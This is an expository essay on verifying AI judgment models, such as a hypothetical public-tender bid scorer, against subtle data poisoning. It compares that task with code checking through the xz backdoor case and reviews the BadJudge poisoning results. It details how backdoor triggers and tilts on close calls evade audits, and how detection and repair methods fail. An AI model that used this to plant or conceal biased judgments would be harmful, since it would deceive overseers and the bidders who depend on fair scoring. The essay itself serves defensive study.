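# Verifying AI judgment against subtle data poisoning, and why checking code is easier

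## Judgment skills, data poisoning and what it means to verify

A judgment skill is a procedure for which no written rule determines the correct output. Examples include grading essays, ranking grant proposals and deciding whether a colleague's code is good enough to use. Large language models now do a good deal of this work, either because they were trained for the task or because they can follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers use the term "judge model" for a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems, and most measurements of machine judgment come from that use.

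Data poisoning means deliberately altering a system's training data to change its later behaviour. Poisoning a judgment skill can bias its verdicts slightly, or only in situations the attacker has chosen, while the skill still passes its tests. Verifying the skill means finding out whether this has happened.

Ordinary software is the standard of comparison. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, and its programmers can often state in advance what that output must be. A specification states precisely what a program must output for every input. The specification for a program that sorts a list of prices can be one sentence: the output contains exactly the prices in the input, in ascending order.

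A public agency that buys road repairs might use a skill to score suppliers' written bids from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), based on price, delivery record and the quality of the work plan. The Georgia Technology Authority (2025) has already introduced a framework that uses AI to partly automate the evaluation of vendor bids, some of them worth millions of dollars. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes the pressures behind such projects, which include more proposals, shorter timelines and too few staff. The bid scorer has no specification comparable to the sorting program's. The agency can write that a 4 means "a strong bid with minor weaknesses", but someone still has to decide which weaknesses are minor.

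### Where the skill lives, and how poison gets in

The bid scorer could be a trained model whose standard for a good supplier exists only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *One for All* (2025) tested language models on rating suppliers as Good, Fair, Average or Poor. Some were open models that the researchers had tuned for the task with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker with access to the archive of past bids could poison such a model by raising one supplier's scores in some of the records before training. The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Poison can also enter earlier, in the web text from which the underlying model first learned. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, stress that poisoned examples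 leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished model. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes, so a tiny poison fraction does not by itself mean that a model is safe.

The skill could instead be stored in a skill file, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. (An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop.) The attacker then edits the text rather than the weights, or publishes a tainted file on a marketplace for others to install. One added sentence about giving weight to long experience in the region would favour the incumbent supplier and still read like ordinary procurement advice.

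Finally, an agent may store lessons from past work, such as a note that bids with a certain type of work plan tended to run late. The attacker can edit these notes or plant material in the cases the agent draws them from. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, describes how compromises accumulate in stored state. If an agent summarises a tainted conversation, for example, the summary is tainted too. The essay traces this to the design of language models, which take in trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of text, with nothing to mark which parts have authority. This matters a great deal for the bid scorer because every bid is written by an interested party. The essay reports no experiment, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

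The term "data poisoning" first referred to attacks on training data. Extending it to instruction files and stored notes seems reasonable, because the attacker's aim and the verifier's problem are much the same in all three.

The people best placed to do any of this are often insiders. Albania's government has presented an AI system named Diella as a way to rid public tenders of corruption. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian news account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors suspect heads of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. No court has convicted them, and Diella's development is not among the suspect contracts. Erjon Curraj, a digital transformation specialist the investigators interviewed, asked who controls the system's data and who guarantees its integrity. Those questions would be fair even if no one at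 the agency were under suspicion.

### Always-on bias and triggered backdoors

An always-on bias is planted behaviour that skews judgments without needing any special condition. A bid scorer with such a bias might score one supplier a third of a point too high in every tender. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or situation. The trigger might be an odd turn of phrase in the cover letter or a contract above a certain value. Either can serve a secret loyalty, meaning planted behaviour that covertly favours a particular person or organisation, called the principal. Banerjee and Aarne reserve that term for a more ambitious case, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They think current models lack the ability to do this, but a bid scorer can favour one company without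 it.

A planted tilt is subtle because each individual judgment remains defensible. If a bid falls between a 3 and a 4, a competent evaluator could honestly justify either score. A poisoned skill that gives the favoured supplier a 4 in such cases and its rivals a 3 never issues a score that a reviewer could call wrong. The bias lies in the pattern of scores, and a trigger makes that pattern rare, so the supplier's average score hardly changes.

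Opening the files to inspection does not solve this problem. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Prime Minister Edi Rama promising that losing bidders will be able to check every page of an AI-assisted tender by hand. Such checks can catch a missing document or a wrong sum, but a bidder who reads one tender will not see that the close calls across two hundred tenders favored the same side.

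Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about always-on bias, and they rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Their example is a general-purpose model with a political slant, which would show up on many topics and in a model that its developer tests heavily. The claim is plausible for that case, but it does not carry over to a tilt of a fraction of a point towards one road-repair firm, because no standard evaluation exists for that.

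### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester whether an output is correct. The classic account of testing without one is a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if using the oracle would take impractical effort. One of her cases is a program that people write because they do not know the answer.

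Sorting is easy to verify. A tester who has never seen the program can check its output against the specification alone, by reading through it once to confirm the order and then confirming that no price was lost or added. No comparable check can settle whether a bid deserved a 3 rather than a 4. The scale also makes verification harder, because, as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, a five-point scale gives the same score to answers of different quality. Near the boundary between two scores, a small difference in quality becomes a whole point, and that is where a bias is easiest to plant and hardest to dispute.

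The obvious substitute is a panel of human experts, which helps, but expert judgment is itself unreliable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) studied requests for experiment time at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It describes human scoring as prone to reviewer bias and inconsistency, and the rankings it obtained from language models correlated with the human rankings at anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.2 does not by itself show whether the model or the reviewers were wrong. The study also looked at the publications that later came out of the experiments, and the models did no worse than the reviewers at picking proposals with high publication potential. An agency could likewise wait to see which suppliers finish on time, but it would learn this only for the suppliers it chose, and perhaps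 years after the award.

Weyuker's fallback was to write a second program independently for the same job, so that disagreement between the two would point to an error. With judgment skills, disagreement is too common to be a useful sign of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, fifty times per task. The models' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29. If two untampered judges disagree on about a quarter of close cases, a planted bias that affects a few per cent of those cases is hard to detect by comparing them.

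Partial oracles exist for some judgments. For example, a tester can swap the suppliers' names on two bids and check that each bid's score stays the same, without knowing what either score should be. A change is good evidence of bias tied to names, but the test doesn't check for bias tied to a phrase in the work plan.

### Why the same bid can get two scores

Unlike the sorting program, a language model may also give the same bid a score of 3 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. This difference is more visible, and people often take it for the main one. The non-determinism has several sources.

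Random sampling is the best-known source of variation in a language model's output. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every candidate token, converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A parameter called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variability in AI agents, explains that the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At temperature zero the software normally skips the draw and takes the most likely token.

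Numerical differences remain even then. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, batch size affects the order of the additions, and no user controls how busy the server is. The team asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and further splits followed. After the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000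 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

Verdicts can also change when the input is reworded in ways that shouldn't matter. Yagubyan wrote two versions of the judging instructions with the same meaning, one asking for "an impartial judge" and the other for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" who works step by step. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' relative preferences are often consistent while their absolute ratings are not, and that ratings shift with the rating format. This is a problem for a skill that issues scores from 1 to 5. An agent adds further variation when it retrieves different notes or reads a changed web page between runs, because the model then receives different input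 even though the user typed the same request.

In Yagubyan's test, a single verdict differed from the judge's own majority verdict 13.6% of the time on average. Setting the temperature to zero cut this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of these disagreements may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first rather than chance. When the same models scored answers singly on a ten-point scale, repeated scores for one answer typically varied by about 0.6 of a point. Both models are now old, and the test deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which makes disagreements more likely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer and larger models were more consistent, though they often still fell short of the usual standards of reliability.

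### What a fixed seed leaves unsolved

Repeatability is an engineering problem with known solutions. Given the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic, a model is a deterministic function, as Hydari and Iqbal set out formally. But repeatability alone does not make the bid scorer an ordinary program for which ordinary checks are enough.

A small calculation shows why they will not. Suppose the model has read a borderline bid, and only the tokens "3" and "4" have any real chance of coming next. Let d be the raw score of "4" minus the raw score of "3". At temperature 1, the standard conversion of scores into probabilities gives

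P(4) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Let d be −0.4 in the clean model, so that the bid receives a 4 in about 40% of runs. Let the poison add 0.8 whenever the bid comes from the favoured supplier. Then d is +0.4, and the bid receives a 4 in about 60% of runs. At temperature zero the clean model answers 3 every time and the poisoned one answers 4 every time. Removing the noise has turned a modest tilt into a guaranteed extra point on this bid, and a tester who reruns the poisoned model will see perfect consistency. With a fixed seed at temperature 1, the two models give different scores for only about a fifth of the possible random draws, so a tester who sticks to one seed may see no difference at all. A clearly weak bid, with d at −3, gets a 3 from both models at temperature zero. The poison acts on the close calls and leaves the rest alone. (Real judge models usually write out some reasoning before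 the score, which complicates the sums but not the point.)

A model can score consistently and still be badly biased, even when nobody has tampered with it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with those of nine human raters. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and were 23 points too high on average. The judges were weak models and the answers came from GPT-2, a much older and weaker one, so the figures are poor evidence about current systems. The bias was also unusually easy to detect, because the nine raters agreed almost perfectly and so gave Tiwari reference scores that a procurement office would not have.

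Some sorting programs choose at random how to divide up the list, so they take a different route on every run. They are still easy to check, because the specification applies to the output whatever the route. Without a specification, a tester who gets a score of 3 on every run still can't tell whether it is right.

A seed also doesn't make a model's logic readable. If a programmer had slipped in a line of code adding a point for supplier 4471, a reviewer could find the line and ask what it was for. Poisoning a trained model slightly shifts a great many numbers, so there is no such line to find. A skill file is easier to check because anyone can read it. But Yagubyan's two sets of instructions were also readable, and a reader would have expected them to produce the same verdicts.

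Repeatability is still useful. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs as a diagnostic, and an agency with a trusted earlier version of its bid scorer can use them to show that a score changed because the model changed, not by chance. Noise also means that a tester must examine more bids to detect a small bias. Non-determinism is therefore part of the difficulty, though it is the smaller and more tractable part.

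### Three questions for a verifier

A verifier who suspects the bid scorer may ask:

1. Is the skill poisoned?
2. Where is the poison?
3. Has the repair removed it?

In ordinary code, a reviewer who finds the malicious line often learns both that the program is compromised and where, and can delete the line and test again. In a judgment skill, a reviewer can learn one of these things without learning the other or knowing how to fix the problem.

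To check whether the skill is poisoned, the verifier can run a black-box audit, which tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. If the auditor knows or guesses the planted behaviour, the audit can measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which that behaviour appears. But a bias can arise without poisoning, as it did in Tiwari's model, which overscored by 23 points. To show that someone planted a bias, the verifier needs evidence of where it came from. Provenance, a record of where data or software came from and who changed it, can supply that evidence.

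An audit may show that the scorer favours one supplier without identifying which of 10,000 past evaluations caused the bias. To find the poisoned ones, the verifier can screen the records or use white-box inspection, which examines the model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a bid). Any such screen has a false positive rate, the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 records are poisoned, and a screen with a 2% false positive rate catches all 50. It also flags 199 clean records, so about four out of five flagged records are clean.

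Removal is the hardest to confirm, because the attack success rate may fall to zero for the trigger the verifier knows about while a different trigger still works. Schneier and Raghavan state that further training preserves backdoors, and that wiping an agent's stored context removes the contamination only by discarding everything useful too. An alternative is a certificate, which is a proof that a given output would stay the same under a stated amount of poisoning. If the agency held one for a bid's score that covered up to 20 altered records, it would know those records had not changed the score without having to find them. It would still have to trust that the attacker altered no more than 20, and the certificate would not show whether the bid had deserved that score in the first place.

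## How code is checked, and how the xz backdoor was found

In the spring of 2024, software engineers discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a data compression package that comes with most Linux systems. They located the code responsible and removed it. The case is a fair test of the idea that code is easier to check than judgment, because the malicious releases had already got past the routine checks, including reviewers, automated tests and several Linux distributions.

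### How the attacker got in

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". In October 2021 an account called "Jia Tan" sent its first patch, and it went on to send other small, harmless improvements. That date comes from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled from the public record. In 2022 two other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. By the end of that year Jia Tan had commit access, which let it change the project's code directly.

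The database developer Andres Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* and explained that the malicious code had two parts. Most of it was disguised in two of the project's test files. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to test against, and nobody expects to be able to read them. The other part was a small change to a build script, the instructions that turn source code into a working program. That change was in the release archives that distributions download, but not in the public repository where reviewers would look.

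When certain distributions built their packages, the script unpacked the hidden code and added it to liblzma, the library that does xz's compression. Debian, Fedora and some other systems had modified sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, and their modified version loaded liblzma indirectly. On those systems the attacker could run commands without logging in. Jia Tan published the first malicious version on 24 February 2024 and a second on 9 March.

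### A login that took half a second too long

Freund found the backdoor by accident, and in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) he wrote that it "really required a lot of coincidences." He was doing small speed tests and wanted little else running on the machine. He noticed sshd using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced this to liblzma but could not identify the function. He then remembered an odd warning from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, during his tests of the Postgres database a few weeks earlier.

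With the backdoored library installed, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. No specification gave the correct time, but Freund could use the older library's time for the same request on the same machine as a partial oracle.

Others had also seen the Valgrind warning, which appeared on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a decoy fix and, a day later, replaced the two test files with new versions that removed the real cause. Jia Tan said the files were replaced because a constant random seed would make them easier to reproduce.

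Freund told Debian and a private list of distributors about the backdoor on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version of xz that day. He published his findings the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised users in *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) to downgrade to a clean version such as 5.4.6. On 30 March Debian halted its package builds and began reinstalling its build machines. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoor had reached some testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, but Freund apparently found it before anyone used it.

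### From a symptom to a line of code

Freund had never studied this code and described himself as "not a security researcher". He made as much progress as he did largely because he could replay the program exactly. He ran sshd with the backdoor active and then inactive, recorded the path the processor took each time, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. Then he set a debugger to stop just before that point. This method works because sshd normally takes the same path under the same conditions, so a divergence must have a cause.

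The backdoor stayed dormant under some debugging tools, and the slowdown disappeared when Freund first started the server by hand. He had to work out which conditions triggered the slowdown before he could reproduce it.

Other people could then check his claim. Florian Weimer extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect installations that were probably vulnerable. Finding a backdoor in unfamiliar code is often very hard, but confirming one is much easier after someone has pointed to it.

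Comparing versions was just as useful. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work commit by commit, and his notes are on the Tukaani project's site. In one commit, a stray full stop at the start of a line had disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Collin also compared Jia Tan's earlier release archives with the repository and found nothing malicious. He regenerated some of the archived files and got identical copies. The PDF files contained timestamps and were hard to reproduce, so he judged those by their appearance and size.

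Language models can help to read such differences. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT5 and GPT5 mini summarised the changes between a clean compiled liblzma and the backdoored one, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT5 correctly judged them malicious from either model's summaries, while GPT5 mini judged them benign from its own. The backdoor was already well known by then, so this is weak evidence that either model would have caught it in time.

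*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that automates more of the search. Lily uses a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of automatically varied inputs. For each input, Lily records the kinds of request the software makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if the new version of the software makes a combination of requests that its usual test inputs never produce and that the old version does not make on the same input.

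The team tested Lily on 13 programs, not including xz, using a mixture of real and invented backdoors. In ten-minute runs, it caught the backdoor 90% of the time in single commits and 83% in whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on clean commits and 4.3% of runs on clean releases. In a real backdoored release of the file-transfer server vsFTPd, Lily narrowed a change of 1,407 lines to seven. Real backdoors are rare, so most alarms in daily use would be false, but a reviewer can usually check one by reading fewer than a dozen lines.

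Lily is vulnerable to a kind of data poisoning. It learns what is normal from inputs saved during earlier checks, so an attacker who plants suitable inputs can make a later backdoor look ordinary. When the researchers planted 100 such inputs, Lily's detection rate fell. A stricter mode discarded the planted inputs but risked more false alarms.

### Code that no test has run

Code coverage records which lines or branches of a program ran during testing. A backdoor triggered by a secret password will probably never run in a test, so the tests will pass. The coverage report will still list the backdoor's branch as not run, and a reviewer can ask what it is for.

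Fuzzing coverage is often low. Across 337 commits in 12 projects, ten minutes of fuzzing reached about 32% of the changed lines on average. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that deliberately hiding code from a fuzzer could backfire, because the gap in the coverage report may draw attention. But someone has to read the report, and when coverage is this low, a deliberate gap may not stand out among the many innocent ones.

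In July 2023 the xz attacker, Jia Tan, reduced even this risk by switching off, for fuzzing builds only, a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Cox notes that the change may have been innocent in itself. A coverage report on the repository would not have listed the malicious machine code anyway, because it was in data files rather than the source.

### Whether the program matches its source

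Most people install programs that a compiler has already translated from source code into machine code. Reading the source is little help if the installed program was built from different code. A build is reproducible if building the software twice under the same conditions gives bit-for-bit identical files. Anyone can then rebuild the program from its published source and check whether the result matches the distributor's copy.

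Since May 2026, Debian has required new packages to be reproducible before they enter its testing version, from which it prepares its next stable release (*bits from the release team*, 2026). In a follow-up, Paul Gevers (2026) added that some packages would get exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put the share of successful rebuilds at over 98%, though that count may not cover the whole archive.

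An ordinary rebuild would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because building the malicious archive twice gives the same malicious library. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes building from both the archive that the maintainer uploaded and the snapshot that GitHub generates from the repository. If the differences between the archive and the snapshot are harmless, the finished libraries should match.

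Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, tried this comparison on the backdoored version. The two libraries were identical because the backdoor targeted other distributions and had not activated on NixOS. When he changed a setting so that it did activate, the libraries differed. One was 258 kilobytes and the other 210, and the larger one contained a function name known from analyses of the attack. The comparison therefore detects the backdoor only on a system where the backdoor gets into the finished program.

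A deeper problem is that the compiler itself could be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The malicious compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it makes the copy do both of these things too. The attacker can then delete every trace of the attack from the compiler's source code. The source will look clean to anyone who reads it, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another malicious one.

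Malka calls this kind of attack "completely undetectable", which is too strong. David A. Wheeler published a way to detect it in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from a different origin, and it has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program will differ from the suspect in its machine code, because two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source dictates.
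2. Use that program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler was produced by compiling its own source with itself, the two files will be identical. If it contains Thompson's attack, they will differ unless the second compiler contains a matching attack. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as they do not affect this compilation. Compilation must also be deterministic, because otherwise the files could differ even without an attack. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source.

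### What a proof covers

Tests and comparisons examine particular inputs or files, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the main proof, which covers about 8,700 lines of C code, in 2009.

They first wrote a specification of what the kernel may do in response to each request. They then proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow, using software that checks every logical step. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including crashes and writing outside the intended area of memory. A secret branch that gave one program extra privileges would also make the proof fail, because the specification does not allow that behaviour.

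The work took about 20 person-years, including the tools. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The proof does not show that the specification is what users need or rule out information leaks through timing.

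A proof of this kind about xz's source code would not have stopped the attack by itself, because the build process added the malicious code. The theorem would still have been true of the source, but it would not have applied to the library on people's machines. A proof protects users only if they can also confirm that they are running the program it covers.

### How much of this was luck

Calling the xz story a success for open code is too generous. The malicious versions were public for nearly five weeks. A standard tool produced a warning, but a false explanation was enough to get it dismissed. If the hidden code had run faster, Freund would have had no slow login to investigate. Kokkonis and colleagues say that manual review and luck also stopped earlier attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. Nobody knows how many other attempts succeeded undetected.

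Code checking also has a mathematical limit, given by Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program ever opens a secret login. For any harmless program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then opens a secret login. The new program opens the login only if Q finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in general.

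Despite Rice's theorem, a checker can be useful if it handles most programs and returns "don't know" for the rest, and maintainers can refuse any contribution they cannot understand. Programmers can also write code with a proof in mind, as the seL4 team did with their kernel. The theorem had little to do with the xz failure, which happened because nobody looked inside the test files or compared the build script with its usual version.

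The lack of specifications is a bigger practical problem. A compression library has one obvious requirement, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the backdoored xz could meet it. Nobody had written down that the library must not interfere with the login program that loads it, and a complete list of such prohibitions would never end. Most software also lacks a complete specification, so the sorting program from the previous section is an unusually easy case.

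Removal has limits too. Collin (2024), in *xz backdoor*, reports that the project left the malicious test files in the repository's history, where they are harmless without the build script. But the Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that in August 2025 the security firm Binarly found backdoored copies of the finished library in several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made software environments. Investigators can tell whether a particular copy is bad or clean, but they can't confirm that every bad copy is gone.

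### What carries over to a trained model

Banerjee and Aarne contrast data poisoning with a code modification that security tools can flag. No tool flagged xz as malicious before Freund did, so they overstate the contrast when the attacker is careful. The advantage of code was clearest once someone became suspicious. The table lists the properties that helped and whether a trained model such as the bid scorer shares them.

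| Property | Ordinary code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Usually | Yes, with the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic |
| Readable comparison of versions | Yes, from source | No; the numbers differ but have no plain meaning |
| Tracing behaviour to its cause | Often to a few lines | Only in part |
| Coverage of untested parts | Yes | No useful equivalent |
| Rebuilding from source | Often, bit for bit | Possible in principle, but expensive |
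| Specification to prove against | For some programs | Not for judgment, though narrower proofs exist |
| Confirmed removal | Yes, for a known backdoor in a given copy | Only by going back to a clean version or retraining |

Comparing versions of a model doesn't reveal poisoning, because a legitimate update changes the weights as widely as a poisoned one. A reviewer who compares last month's bid scorer with this month's will see differences everywhere in either case, whereas Collin could look at a single full stop in the xz code and see what it did.

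Coverage has the opposite problem, because in most common designs nearly all of a model's weights help produce every output. Testing a single bid would give coverage close to 100% without showing whether the model has a trigger that no test has tried. An auditor would have no list of unvisited branches to check.

Rebuilding a model has the same weakness as the plain rebuild of xz. A model's "source" is its training data and training program. If an agency repeated the training exactly, it would get the same weights, which would be good evidence that nobody had swapped the finished model for another. But if fifty of the past bids were poisoned, the rebuilt model would also include their effect.

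The largest practical difference between code and a trained model may be how easily tampering can be removed. An agency can do what Debian did first and restore a version of its bid scorer from before the tampering, if it kept one and knows when the tampering began. Collin removed the malicious files but kept most of Jia Tan's other work, including a substantial improvement to the decompression code, because each change was separate and he could read it. In a model, the effects of fifty poisoned bids and 9,950 honest ones are mixed together in the same weights. To remove only the effects of the poisoned bids, the agency would have to find those fifty records and retrain the model without them.

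## A poisoned grading model and the limits of testing its scores

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models that grade written answers from 1 to 5, much as the bid scorer grades bids. Their main judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model that they trained on 100,000 graded answers. They also built a second small model that put the trigger into every answer it wrote, and had the judge grade its answers to 80 questions. GPT-4o-mini, which the team used as an outside reference, gave these answers a poor average score of about 1.6, so a high score from the judge almost certainly came from the poison.

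### What the attacker could change

The team compared three levels of access to the judge's training data. At the lowest level, the attacker can write some of the text but not the grades, like someone who plants web pages for a developer to collect. At the middle level, a dishonest annotator writes and grades examples but does not choose which ones enter the training set. At the highest level, the attacker controls everything, like someone who publishes a finished model for others to download. For the bid scorer, these attackers might be a supplier whose old bids are in the archive, an official who scored some of those bids, and a contractor who delivers the trained model.

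At each level, the team poisoned 10% of the examples. They tried three triggers: a rare meaningless word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The table shows the judge's average score for the contestant before and after poisoning.

| What the attacker controlled | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and grades | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
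| Text, grades and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker had full access, every trigger worked, and 94% of the answers with the rare word got the top score of 5. An attacker who could only plant text did much worse. The rare word raised the average by one point, a fifth of the scale, but only one answer in 80 got a 5. The other two triggers slightly lowered the score. The abstract's claim that web poisoning inflates scores by 20% therefore holds for only one of the three triggers.

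An attacker with full access needed much less poison. Poisoning 1% of the examples, about 1,000, raised the contestant's average score from 1.4 to 4.6. This is the basis of the paper's best-known claim, that 1% poisoning triples a score. A table in the appendix instead reports a rise from 2.03 to 4.54 for the 1% test, which is closer to a doubling. In both accounts, the judge gave its top score to more than three-quarters of the poor answers.

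Qwen and Llama judges of similar size were also vulnerable. A trigger in the question or grading rubric worked too, though less often than one in the answer. When the judge compared two answers instead of grading one, answers with the rare word won 95% of the comparisons. Answers with the style or sentence trigger won 10% or fewer, less than before the poisoning.

The team also tested two other kinds of judge with 10% poisoning. A toxicity judge, which screens prompts for harmful content, passed toxic prompts 89% of the time according to the abstract, but 83% according to the results table. The clean model already passed 45%. A reranker, which orders search results, ranked the poisoned document first for 97% of 6,980 queries, compared with under 1% for a clean document. The reranker result is more striking because its starting point was so low.

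The team tested whether ordinary checks would detect the poisoning by measuring how often the judge's score for a clean answer exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's. The clean judge's scores matched only 42.5% of the time. Across the main runs, poisoning lowered this figure by 2.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8. With 80 answers, chance alone moves such a percentage by five or six points, so a poisoned judge could easily be mistaken for a mediocre unpoisoned one. But in the 1% run, the appendix shows agreement falling from 45% to 22.5%, which a careful tester would notice.

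The attack was also crude, since it gave very bad answers perfect scores. Someone who wanted to bias a tender would only need to raise some scores from 3 to 4. Tong and colleagues showed that a judge readily learns a planted association, but they did not test a change this small, so their results leave open how hard a subtle association would be to detect.

### Repairing the judge without finding the trigger

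The team first tried to detect poisoned inputs. One method, ONION, removes each word in turn and flags a text that becomes much more predictable without it. It flagged 94% of the answers that contained the rare word, but also 82.5% of the clean ones. A second method, BKI, searches for words that cause abrupt changes in the model's activations. It missed every rare-word and style trigger and flagged 20% of clean answers.

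In the third check, the team used Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, to judge whether the poisoned model's written reasons matched its scores. It caught 26% of the rare-word cases and wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean ones, so an answer it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one it passed.

Repair went better. The table shows the results for the rare word with full access.

| Defence | Top scores from the 1-to-5 judge | Wins from the judge that compares answers |
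|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.3% | No figure |
| Merging with another model | 0% | 58.8% |

Model merging averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting model. The team merged the 1-to-5 judge with the judge that compares answers. Although both were poisoned, the merged model gave the contestant an average score of 1.62, down from 4.9. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. Merging takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, which makes it attractive to an agency that suspects its bid scorer is poisoned but has found no evidence.

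Merging reduced the attack to "near 0%", as the abstract describes, only for the 1-to-5 judge. In comparisons, the merged model still preferred the contestant 58.8% of the time, up from 22.5% before the poisoning. For the weakest attacker, merging raised the contestant's wins from 31% to 46%. The team attributes the successes to averaging, which they say dilutes the backdoor. They take this explanation from *BadMerging*, a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that mainly examines backdoors built to survive merging, so an attacker who expects this defence may be able to defeat it.

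### How little research there is on poisoned judges

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) reviewed 863 works on the security of judge models and selected 45 for close study. BadJudge is the only one of the 45 that poisons a judge's training data. Most of the other attacks work after training, by hiding instructions or misleading text in the material the judge grades. The survey lists such manipulation as an open problem, along with biases related to the order, length and style of answers, but it does not list defence against poisoning.

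The survey included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so it may have missed relevant work. Even so, an agency looking for a proven way to check a poisoned judge would find little guidance.

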